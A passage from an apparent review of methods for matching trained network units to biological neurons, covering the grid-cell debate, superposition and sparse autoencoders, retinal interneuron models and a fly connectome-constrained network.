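Real place cells also differ from these targets. Their firing fields vary in size, and many cells have more than one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units several fields of various sizes, the networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared. Recorded place cells also lack the dip below zero that the subtraction creates around each field. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the dip as inhibition that grid cells send to place cells with neighbouring fields. This is possible,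 since a silent neuron's firing rate is zero however strongly other neurons inhibit it, but the shape of the target still has no direct support.

### Why this target favours hexagons

In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, worked out which patterns the hidden units should form. Let P be a table of target outputs, with a row for each location and a column for each output unit. Let G be the corresponding table of hidden activity, and W the weights from the hidden units to the output. Training tries to minimise the error

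‖P − GW‖².

Suppose that W always takes its best value and that a single hidden unit has the pattern g, with a fixed total squared activity. The error is then smallest when g maximises

gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ.

Σ gives the similarity between the target outputs at each pair of locations. If the output units cover the floor evenly, this similarity depends only on the distance between the locations. The best patterns are then waves (parallel stripes of high and low activity) or sums of waves. Each wave has a wave number k, equal to 2π divided by the distance between neighbouring stripes of high activity. Training favours waves with the wave numbers at which the target has the most *Fourier power*, a measure of how much the target varies at that scale.

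For a narrow bell curve minus a wide one, the power is proportional to the square of

α₁σ₁² exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂² exp(−σ₂²k²/2),

where α₁ and σ₁ are the height and width of the narrow curve, and α₂ and σ₂ those of the wide one. The softmax gives both curves the same total, so α₁σ₁² = α₂σ₂² and the two terms cancel at k = 0. The table compares three targets, with the wide curve twice as wide as the narrow one:

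| k × σ₁ | Power of a single Gaussian | Power of a difference with equal heights | Power of a difference of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 2.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.96 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1.50 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A wave number of zero means the same activity everywhere, which carries no information about position. Only the difference of softmaxes peaks at a nonzero wave number, about 0.96/σ₁. This corresponds to stripes about 6.5σ₁ apart, or 78 cm for a σ₁ of 12 cm, so doubling the width of the target doubles the spacing. The equal-height version has no power at 0.96/σ₁, which helps to explain why the mismatch between the papers and the code mattered so much.

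The power is the same for waves in every direction, so the strongest waves form a ring on a plot of horizontal against vertical wave number. Any mixture of these waves reduces the error equally well, and Sorscher and colleagues found irregular patterns when hidden activity could be negative. If activity cannot be negative, then in theory the best mixture is three equally strong waves whose directions differ by 60°, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

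Intuitively, a ban on negative activity disturbs the hexagonal pattern less than the square one because the hexagonal pattern has shallower troughs. If each wave runs from −1 to 1, the sum of the three waves runs from −1.5 to 3, while the sum of two waves at right angles, which makes a square lattice, runs from −2 to 2. After scaling to equal variance, the lowest points are −1.2 and −2.0. In the full derivation, the ban adds a term that rewards any three waves whose wave vectors (arrows giving each wave's direction and wave number) add up to zero. On a ring, three arrows add up to zero only if they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

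The spectrum of a single Gaussian peaks at zero frequency, so the strongest useful waves are the longest ones that fit in the box. In a square box, these run parallel to the walls and combine into a square lattice. Sorscher and colleagues obtained square grids from broad Gaussian targets, as this predicts.

The derivation does not involve velocity or movement. Sorscher and colleagues found the same three kinds of pattern in a one-layer network that received place-cell activity directly and never had to track a position, so hexagonal units can form without path integration.

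### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the results from the 11,000 networks confirmed their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grids emerge robustly "precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and fail to emerge when it predicts they should not. On this view, many failures with unsuitable targets are not evidence of how fragile grids are with suitable ones.

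In a 2023 rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the reply supported their main point, because if the Fourier power of the training target determines whether grids appear, path integration does not. This seems right, since the theory could predict every pattern correctly without giving any reason to think that grids result from path integration.

In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute how well the theory predicts the patterns. A ring of Fourier power seems necessary for grids, but most networks trained on differences of Gaussians with a suitable ring still had none. According to the theory, non-negative activity should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. When they switched to non-negative units, hexagonal symmetry scores rose, but square symmetry scores rose even more, and the same networks contained both hexagonal and square units.

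The two groups also tested different ranges of target width. According to the rejoinder, the reply showed reliable grids for widths of 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried widths of 8 to 20 cm and found that modest changes could make the grids disappear. They repeated the test with 4,096 hidden units instead of 1,024, to match the other group's networks, and got the same result. Both findings can be true, since grids may be reliable within a narrow range of widths and absent outside it.

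The most important technical dispute is over Gaussian targets, because they are easier to justify biologically. Sorscher's group released code in which these targets produced square grids. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this network was more elaborate than the earlier ones and depended on heavy *dropout*, which randomly silences units during training. With less dropout, the grids vanished but the network still tracked position well. In the simpler networks, units trained with Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm scored lower than filtered noise at almost every degree of blurring.

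Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides accept that a network can path-integrate without grid cells and that the shape of the target matters. Sorscher and colleagues describe outputs with a surrounding dip as essential. The two sides disagree about how reliably grids appear when the theory allows them, whether Gaussian targets are enough, and whether "trained to path integrate" is a fair summary of what produced the grids. The last disagreement matters most for interpreting units, because a reader who knows only the summary would attribute the grids to the wrong cause.

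### What path integration does add

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, give path integration a more specific role, which is to align the units' lattices. Without it, a target with a ring of Fourier power produces hexagonal units whose lattices fall into two groups, rotated by 30° relative to each other, which experimenters have not observed in the brain. When a network must also path-integrate, the lattices line up as they do in a real module. This makes sense because, in an aligned module, the active cell and the animal's movement determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. If the lattices were rotated, this rule would change from place to place.

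Dorrell and Whittington are not troubled by sensitivity to parameters, since the brain might have the right ones, but they see the target's unrealistic shape as a more serious problem. They also argue that several modules appear only with a different training objective, one that gives little credit for further separating the codes of two places that are already easy to tell apart. They know of only two models that produce several aligned modules in this way, one of their own and one from Schaeffer's group. The model from Schaeffer's group has no place-cell targets.

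The review also notes that in some standard recurrent networks, band-like units, which respond in stripes across the floor, appear to do the path integration, whereas in the leading models of the brain's circuit, grid cells do it. These networks can still track position without their grid units. A network could therefore contain units with convincing grids but not rely on them to solve the task.

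The journal's referees thought the review overstated the experimental evidence that animals need grid cells for path integration, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to soften the claim. One referee added that real grid cell modules are less uniform than theorists assume, because their cells differ slightly in orientation and spacing. Sorscher's networks show loosely similar variation, which nobody seems to have designed into the training target.

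### Grids without place-cell targets

Wang and colleagues avoided the disputed target. They trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what a simulated animal would sense next from its speed, its turning and a partly masked version of its current sensations. The sensations came from 1,024 random patterns that varied smoothly across the floor, and no output unit was trained to represent position. After training, 307 units had place-like fields and 58 were classified as grid-like.

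This is an advance on the earlier networks because the target no longer contains an obvious ring. The similarity between sensations falls with distance, so the Fourier power should peak at zero frequency, as it does for a single Gaussian. The 2019 theory therefore gives no simple reason to expect hexagons.

The evidence for the grids is weaker. Wang and colleagues classified units as grid-like using a threshold of 0.3, while the study of 11,000 networks used 0.8. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the count from 58 to 542. Across ten random seeds, the count at 0.3 averaged 30, with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units barely changed. A comparison with filtered noise would show how many units pass each threshold by chance.

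The variation between seeds also makes it harder to tell what causes the grids. Each unit in the network either excites or inhibits all the units it connects to, as most neurons are thought to do. When Wang and colleagues removed this constraint, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. This drop isn't decisive, because 3 is only 1.4 standard deviations below the average for the unmodified network. Grid-like units also appeared when the network received no information about movement, perhaps because it could infer movement from changes in sensation.

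In a broader test, Wang and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with different amounts of noise, masking and memory decay. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like patterns, judged by the threshold of 0.1, were more common with more noise and did not appear when masking was heavy. The main network had only one module, with an average spacing of about 26 cm. The researchers also chose the smoothing widths of the sensory patterns, which were between 6 and 12 cm. Changing these widths would test whether the grid spacing changes with them.

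### Varying the target

An investigator who controls the training can do the same for any match. The alternative targets should carry the same information in different formats, as coordinates and bell curves do for position, and the networks should learn them about equally well. The task is a plausible cause if the units keep their tuning across formats; otherwise, the match reflects the target more than the task. In Zipser and Andersen's model of area 7a, for example, the gain fields depended strongly on the output format. If a network is too large to retrain, the investigator can compare existing networks that learned to produce different outputs.

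The investigator should also report every combination of settings tried, including those that produced no match. Picking the one network out of 50 that resembles the brain inflates the match in the same way as picking the best of many units. Retraining the chosen design with new random seeds is a minimum check, and it would have exposed the one successful network among the 1,086.

Another useful test is whether anyone could have predicted the neurons' tuning from the network before knowing about the neurons. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is highly improbable for grid cells. A difference of softmaxes does not make path integration more accurate, so a researcher who had never heard of grid cells would have had little reason to choose it, let alone adjust its width until hexagons appeared.

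A model built with known neurons in mind can still gain support by predicting something new. In older models of grid cells, theorists chose the connections by hand to produce hexagons. These models also predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relation to each other in different environments and behavioural states, and later recordings confirmed it. In Wang and colleagues' network, as in rats, grid patterns break up from one corridor to the next in a maze of narrow parallel corridors. The network also predicts that place cells in the same maze will keep firing at the locations they preferred in the open box.

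## Units that mix several features

Many hidden units respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, but the comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a unit responds to only one. No simple candidate function describes these mixed units. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as fur or printed letters) than it has units, so each unit helps represent several. If this explanation is right, investigators need to separate the features before comparing them with neurons.

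### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has to keep track of fur, wheels and letters with only two units. Each feature is 1 if it is present in an image and 0 if it is absent, and the units compute

A = fur + letters,
B = wheels + letters.

| Image contains | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 |
| Letters | 1 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows differ, so later layers can distinguish the features. But an image with both fur and wheels produces the same activations as one with letters, so superposition works well only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once.

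Unit A responds strongly to furry animals and to printed pages. If fur and letters occur independently and equally often, a function of fur alone explains half of the unit's variance, and so does a function of letters alone. A more flexible function of fur would do no better, because the other half depends on letters. A function of both features would fit perfectly, but an investigator would have to think of that pair, and 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs.

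Now suppose a second network stores the same three features in a different way:

C = fur + wheels,
D = wheels − letters.

Each feature still produces its own pattern of activity, but no unit in one network correlates above 0.5 with any unit in the other. A linear mapping can undo a rotation of the units but not this difference. The best weighted sum of A and B explains only a third of the variance in C or D.

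Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that if one network has a separate unit for each feature and another mixes n features equally in each unit, the best-matched units correlate at only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks, differing only in their random starting weights, to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in each pair mixed their shared features differently. When the researchers compared units by their weights on those features, almost every unit correlated at less than 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

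### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns from the activity of the first. It turns the activity h of a layer into a longer list of feature activities z, then uses that list to rebuild the layer's activity:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁),
ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises the total activity of the features, with strength α. Each column of W₂ is a feature's *direction*, the pattern of unit activity that the feature contributes. Many autoencoders fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the feature activities and enlarging the weights.

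In the first network above, letters produce an activity of 1 in both units. An autoencoder with features for only fur and wheels could rebuild this activity by using both features, at a penalty of 2α. A third feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) could rebuild it alone with an activity of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41α. If letters are common enough, training will favour a separate feature for them. But an image containing both fur and wheels would also activate the letters feature, because it produces the same activity in the two units as letters do.

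Many recent autoencoders, called TopK autoencoders, have no such penalty. They keep the k largest feature activities for each input and set the rest to zero.

To compare the features with a brain, an investigator presents the stimuli, records each feature's responses, and uses these in place of the units' responses. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, did this with six vision networks and scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. The scans measured voxels rather than single neurons, and for each voxel they picked the feature that matched it best. The average correlation was 0.24, and the highest was 0.76. They chose from several hundred thousand features, but with 9,000 photographs, chance alone would produce a best correlation of only about 0.05, so the matches are real. The features that best matched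 face-selective areas also responded to faces.

### Are mixtures easier to interpret than single units?

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, developed an automatic measure of how easy a unit is to interpret. Their *interpretability index* is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. They measured similarity by comparing the activity that the images produce in a separate image-recognition network. The index also works for any direction, meaning a weighted sum of units.

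Klindt and colleagues checked the similarity measure against an earlier experiment. Volunteers had seen nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then guessed which of two new images would activate it strongly. The measure predicted their choices moderately well for early layers of the network ResNet50, with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse for later layers, so they concentrated on an early layer with 256 units.

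The directions came from grouping images that produced similar activity in the layer and averaging the activity of each group. The resulting 256 directions scored higher than both the 256 units and the directions found by a small sparse autoencoder. In a second test, the similarity measure was better at picking out images that activate a direction than images that activate a unit, even when the images activated the directions only moderately.

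Untrained networks also had a gap between directions and units, so the gap does not show that training put features into superposition. The gap may appear without training because images that look alike tend to produce similar activity even in a random network, so grouping images by activity also groups them by appearance.

Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage for directions in two sets of recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex. One covered 449 recording sites and 1,379 images of faces and objects. The other was the set of 159 face neurons that Higgins and colleagues had compared with β-VAEs. The directions also tended to align better with the β-VAEs' latent units than single neurons did. Higgins and colleagues had found that single neurons matched those units better than random mixtures of neurons did. The two results can both hold because Klindt and colleagues looked for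 mixtures that reflected structure in the responses.

Noise may explain part of the advantage in the brain. A neuron's top five images depend partly on random variation in its firing, and combining many neurons averages some of that out. Noise may also help explain why, in human brain scans, directions transferred between people and between scanning sessions better than single voxels did. It cannot explain the result in the image network, whose units have no noise.

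### Comparing networks after separating their features

Longon and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could reveal similarity between networks that superposition hides. In small networks with 16 or 32 units, one-to-one matching scores rose sharply when they compared features instead of units. With eight units, the scores fell, perhaps because the two networks stored few of the same features.

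They then trained two copies each of ResNet50 and a vision transformer on photographs, with different random starting weights. In a late layer of both designs, the autoencoder's features matched better between copies than the units did. In a middle layer, the features matched better than the units in the transformer but worse in ResNet50. Units in middle layers may mix fewer features, in which case the autoencoder's errors would reduce the match more than separating the features improves it.

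To compare the networks with the brain, Longon and colleagues used a linear mapping to predict voxel responses in the higher visual areas of four people. Replacing units with autoencoder features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer in one person, with similar results in the other three. This is encouraging because the autoencoders were trained without any brain data. But Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder may construct new features instead of recovering ones the network already had. It can also improve a linear mapping by supplying more numerous and varied predictors. They controlled for size and sparsity with autoencoders that had random weights, but the improvement could still come from trained features that the network itself never uses.

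Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how much superposition should lower standard similarity scores. They write a network's activity as y = Az, where z lists the features and A has a row for each unit and a column for each feature. The table G = AᵀA then records how much the features overlap in the units. If two networks have the same uncorrelated features, comparing their patterns of similarity between stimuli gives a score of about

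Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²)),

where Tr means the sum of a table's diagonal. For the two small networks above, the score is 0.30, although their features are identical. If two networks mix n features at random into m units each, and m is much smaller than n, the score is roughly m/n. Two networks that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 units would score only about 0.1.

Similarity scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations, some pairs that shared only some of their features scored higher than a pair with identical features, because one network in the identical pair compressed its features into fewer units. The information may still be present when similarity is low. Under compressed sensing theory, if only k of n features are active at once, about k ln(n/k) units can be enough to recover them all, up to a constant factor. For 8 active features out of 1,000,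 this is about 39 units before applying the constant. Autoencoders trained only on the simulated activity restored much of the lost similarity.

Liu and colleagues also compared 630 pairs of layers from the vision networks DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, one layer's features predicted the other layer's activity better than the first layer's units did. Part of this advantage came from the design, because they trained the two autoencoders together to reconstruct each layer's activity from the other layer's features. A nonlinear model trained to make such predictions could outperform a linear mapping from the units even without superposition. Liu and colleagues did not test biological recordings, and they note that similar tuning across animals and species suggests that some prominent features have dedicated neurons.

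### Different runs find different features

Two autoencoders trained on the same activity often find different features, though they should find the same ones if they recover the features the network really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

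Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the small language model GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activity threshold for each feature:

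| Type of autoencoder | Features active per input | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on total activity | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

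The penalty gave the most stable features but rebuilt the activity least accurately. Within TopK, allowing more active features improved accuracy but reduced stability. Even with longer training, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (pieces of text).

The individual directions of unstable features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the layer's activity, so these features are not pure noise. Different runs seem to settle on different axes within a shared region, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale. A match between a neuron and one of these features is therefore partly an accident of the starting weights. Unstable features also matter less to the network's output. Removing them barely affected next-word prediction, whereas removing a quarter as many stable features harmed it much more.

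The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

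Some training methods improve agreement between runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports one and attributes the apparent stability of an earlier method, archetypal autoencoders, to runs that shared their starting weights. A fair test of stability requires different starting weights for each run.

### New choices and false discoveries

An autoencoder also gives investigators more ways to overfit. They can adjust its size, its penalty and the layer it learns from, and the best of 20 autoencoders may match a set of neurons well by chance. Even one autoencoder enlarges the search because it can have many more features than the layer has units. Mao and colleagues, for example, used 16 features for every unit. It is safer to choose the size and penalty before looking at the neurons, based on how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input and how stable its features are, and to keep only features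 that recur across several runs.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a statistical method called *knockoffs* to limit false discoveries. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. A classifier receives both the features and their copies, and a feature counts as a discovery only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M on film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average.

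A feature can go unselected because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal may be too strong. The guarantee also relies on modelling the features' activity with a normal distribution, which fits features that are usually zero poorly. The method still suits comparisons with brains, because a neuron's responses could replace the sentiment labels.

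Recurring features may still be hard to interpret. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image set. The autoencoders explained 89–99% of the variance in the networks' activity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches, then use the description to predict the feature's activity on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with one another.

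The low scores may partly reflect the captions, which leave out much of what an image shows. In a small survey, the model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 across 14 images, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Researchers can't yet rely on any one of these measures to decide which features are worth comparing with neurons.

### Units that large networks share

Superposition need not affect every unit. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that, in one type of classification task, each unit represents exactly one feature if there are as many units as features, activity can't be negative and training keeps activity low. Large networks have more units but probably also represent more features, so we can't tell from theory alone whether single units become easier or harder to interpret as networks grow.

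Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted *Rosetta neurons*, units that recur in independently trained networks. They ran the same text or images through two networks and correlated the activity of every pair of units. A pair counted if each unit was the other's best match. The language models had from about 100 million to 30 billion weights, and the vision networks from about 80 million to 5 billion.

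The number of shared units grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of units and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest language models had about 50 times as many units as the smallest, so the formula implies that they had 7 to 15 times as many shared units, and that the proportion of units that were shared was only 14% to 31% of that in the smallest models. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend, so having more units to search does not explain the growth.

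Dravid and colleagues propose that the most useful features get dedicated units, while the rest stay mixed in ways that differ between networks. Their model predicts that units shared across networks will become more selective as networks grow. In language models, they measured selectivity by how narrowly a unit's output favours particular words. It rose with model size among shared units and stayed near zero among the others. In vision networks, GPT-5.4 judged whether each unit's top 20 images had a single feature in common. It found one more often for shared units in larger networks and less often for the rest.

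One unit in a language model with 6.9 billion weights responded to JavaScript code and had a match in the other network. Dravid and colleagues used its activity to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in several languages, and it reached an F1 score of 0.98. Another unit that responded to JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection. This is one hand-picked example, but F1 is a stricter test than a list of top activating inputs.

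These shared units sit just after an activation function. De Varda and colleagues found only a slight advantage for single units in the residual stream, which has no activation function. In a large network, shared units are a sensible place to start looking for matches with neurons, because they are less likely to be quirks of one training run and there are far fewer of them to search. Investigators probably need to apply an autoencoder or a similar method to most of the other units first.

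## Testing the match on cells and stimuli not used to find it

Shared units and stable features are better places to look for a match, but any search can turn up a match by chance. A match is most convincing when it correctly predicts something about cells or stimuli that did not influence the fitting of the network or the choice of unit.

Testing the match on held-out images from the original set can expose overfitting. A new kind of stimulus can do this too, and may also separate features that varied together in the original images. New cells from other animals are a harder test still, because nobody adjusted the network to fit them. But even if the network was never trained on the recordings, the test may not be independent, because researchers who already know how the cells respond can revise the model until it matches their responses.

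### Interneurons from other retinas

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which drive the ganglion cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells, most of them inhibitory, modify the signals on the way. Bipolar and amacrine cells are *interneurons*, which lie between the input and the output, as hidden units do.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, trained networks to predict the firing of salamander retinal ganglion cells in response to about 50 minutes of jittering photographs. Each network had two hidden layers, each with eight types of unit, and copies of every type covered the image. The networks' predictions for a held-out minute of images came close to the noise ceiling. The training data contained no recordings from interneurons.

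The group then compared the hidden units with 43 interneurons from other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. The cells and the networks both received a flickering random checkerboard, which does not resemble a photograph. For each interneuron, the researchers looked for the single unit whose activity correlated best with the cell's voltage, rather than fitting a weighted sum of units.

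The best unit matched an interneuron about as well as the most similar other recorded interneuron did. The paper shows the correlations as histograms and gives no average in the text. Maheswaranathan and colleagues treat the similarity between interneurons as the upper limit on what to expect from a model. This limit may be too low, because some of the 43 cells probably had no other cell of the same type in the sample.

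The search also covered every position of the 16 types of unit. With 36 × 36 positions in the first layer and 26 × 26 in the second, there were 15,776 candidates. Each match was chosen and scored on the same recording, so the scores must be somewhat inflated. However, the effective number of candidates is much smaller, because neighbouring units respond alike. Chance is also unlikely to explain the matches, because the correlation peaked at one place in the image and fell away around it.

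The controls support the match. Networks that started from different random weights developed very similar units. The units that best matched interneurons also recurred most reliably in networks fitted to other retinas, so they are probably not quirks of one data set. An untrained network would be a useful further control, since any unit that receives input from the right patch of the checkerboard may correlate somewhat with the cell. Most of the evidence comes from *OFF* cells, which respond to darkening, rather than *ON* cells, which respond to brightening. Of the 26 ganglion cells in the training data, 25 were OFF or mixed types.

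Physiologists have used flashes, gratings and moving bars to discover many effects in the retina. The networks trained on photographs also reproduced all but one of the effects tested. The exception was a response to objects that move differently from their background, which appeared only in new networks that the researchers trained on films of swimming fish. Networks trained on random checkerboards reproduced several of the effects weakly or not at all.

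Before this test, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) found in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* that the hidden parts of a simpler model resembled bipolar cells. *Classification and analysis of retinal interneurons by computational structure under natural scenes* fits the same class of network used in this test directly to mouse amacrine cells. This should describe the cells better, but those cells can no longer be used to test the network.

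### From matched units to a mechanism

If the units correspond to interneurons, the way the network combines them is a prediction about the retina's circuit. To extract it, Maheswaranathan and colleagues divided the output r into a contribution from each type of unit in the first layer:

r = Σ A_c, where A_c = z_c × (average of ∂r/∂z_c).

Here z_c is the filtered input to unit c, and ∂r/∂z_c is the sensitivity of the output to that unit. The average covers every stimulus strength from a blank grey screen to the full stimulus. Suppose two units have values of 2 and 1 at full strength, and the output is their sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative, so the output is 2. As the stimulus strengthens, the sensitivity to each unit is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 after that, so it averages 2/3. The contributions are 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to the output of 2.

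For three of the effects, the contributions agreed broadly with explanations physiologists already favoured. For example, ganglion cells fire sooner when a flash is stronger, and in the network this happened because delayed inhibition cut the response short. The *omitted stimulus response* had no accepted explanation. In this response, some ganglion cells fire a burst after a regular series of flashes stops, at a fixed delay from when the next flash was due. If the flashes are 20 milliseconds further apart, the time from the last flash to the burst increases by about 20 milliseconds, so plotting that time against the interval between flashes gives a slope of 1.

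*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) traced the burst in an earlier version of the retina network to one OFF pathway and two ON pathways. One ON pathway was active only when the flashes came quickly, and it peaked earlier than the other, so faster flashes brought the burst forward. The 2023 analysis found two OFF pathways and one ON pathway. In both cases, a reduced network with three pathways reproduced the shift in timing, but an experimenter would look for different cells depending on which analysis they were testing.

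Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, studied the effect in mouse retinas by using strychnine to block inhibition from glycine-releasing amacrine cells. In 12 ganglion cells the burst survived, but its timing no longer followed the flashes (the slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07). They concluded that the timing depends on an inhibitory synapse that weakens with use. Rapid flashes weaken it most, so the burst comes sooner. They judged this result inconsistent with an account based on two excitatory ON pathways, as in the 2019 analysis, and suggested that the network's units had mixed the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of amacrine cells, accepts the role of glycine but notes that nobody has identified the particular cells.

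The experiment does not refute the salamander model outright, because the two species may use different circuits. But the network's design prevents it from reproducing part of what the mouse retina does. At 16 flashes per second, the mouse cells fired a smaller burst after 5 flashes than after 12. The network receives only the last 400 milliseconds of the stimulus. If a burst comes 150 milliseconds after the last flash, it can depend on only the 250 milliseconds before that flash. Both series contain the same flashes in that period, so the network would have to respond identically to them. The network's units can therefore resemble interneurons when the stimulus is a checkerboard, even if the network combines their signals in a way the retina does not.

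### A network with the fly's wiring

The retina study used a search to match units with cells. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) avoided this search in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* by building a network whose units correspond to neurons from the start. They used part of the fruit fly's *connectome*, a map of neurons and their synapses traced from electron microscope images.

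The network has 45,669 units of 64 cell types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome determined which units connect and how many synapses each connection has, and other data determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. This left 734 adjustable parameters: the response speed and resting level of each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted these by training the network to estimate motion in video clips. A second network read out the estimate from the activity at a single instant, so it could not detect motion by itself. The researchers trained 50 networks this way and focused on the 10 that performed best.

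The researchers trained the networks without neural recordings, so they could check the units against 26 published studies. Physiologists had established whether 32 of the cell types prefer brightening or darkening. The median prediction across the networks was right for all 32, and the best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells providing their input are insensitive to direction.

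To find out what produced these results, Lappalainen and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time:

| What the network had | Brightening or darkening | Sensitivity to direction | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Wiring without synapse counts, and training | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
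| Only which cell types connect, and training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The perfect score on 32 cell types is therefore evidence about the wiring rather than about training on motion. An inhibitory connection reverses the response to brightening, so following the signs of the connections from cell to cell may be enough to work out, for most cell types, whether they prefer brightening or darkening. The predictions about direction are better evidence that training on motion matters.

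Networks constrained by both wiring and task still reached different solutions. The 50 networks fell into three groups according to the behaviour of T4c, a cell type that prefers upward motion in the fly. T4c preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and neither in the third. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group's error was less than 0.4% below that of the group with the opposite preference. Across the networks, lower task error correlated with more realistic direction tuning (r = 0.60), so task performance is a useful but not dependable guide to which networks to trust.

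The three groups also show how a recording from one cell type can help test a network's predictions about others. T4 cells receive inhibition from Mi4 cells on one side and Mi9 cells on the other. In the fly, Mi4 cells prefer brightening and Mi9 cells prefer darkening. In the networks where T4c preferred the wrong direction, Mi4 cells preferred darkening and Mi9 cells preferred brightening. Someone who knew only the preferred direction of T4c in the fly could therefore have discarded those networks and correctly predicted the responses of both input cells.

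Even in the best group of networks, Tm4, one of the inputs to T5, responded to brief flashes with the wrong sign. A broader worry is that most of the successful predictions match results published before anyone built the networks. The researchers chose motion as the task because physiologists already knew that the circuit detects it. A fairer test would be to check predictions about cell types that nobody had characterised, such as the prediction that TmY3 may detect motion independently of T4 and T5.

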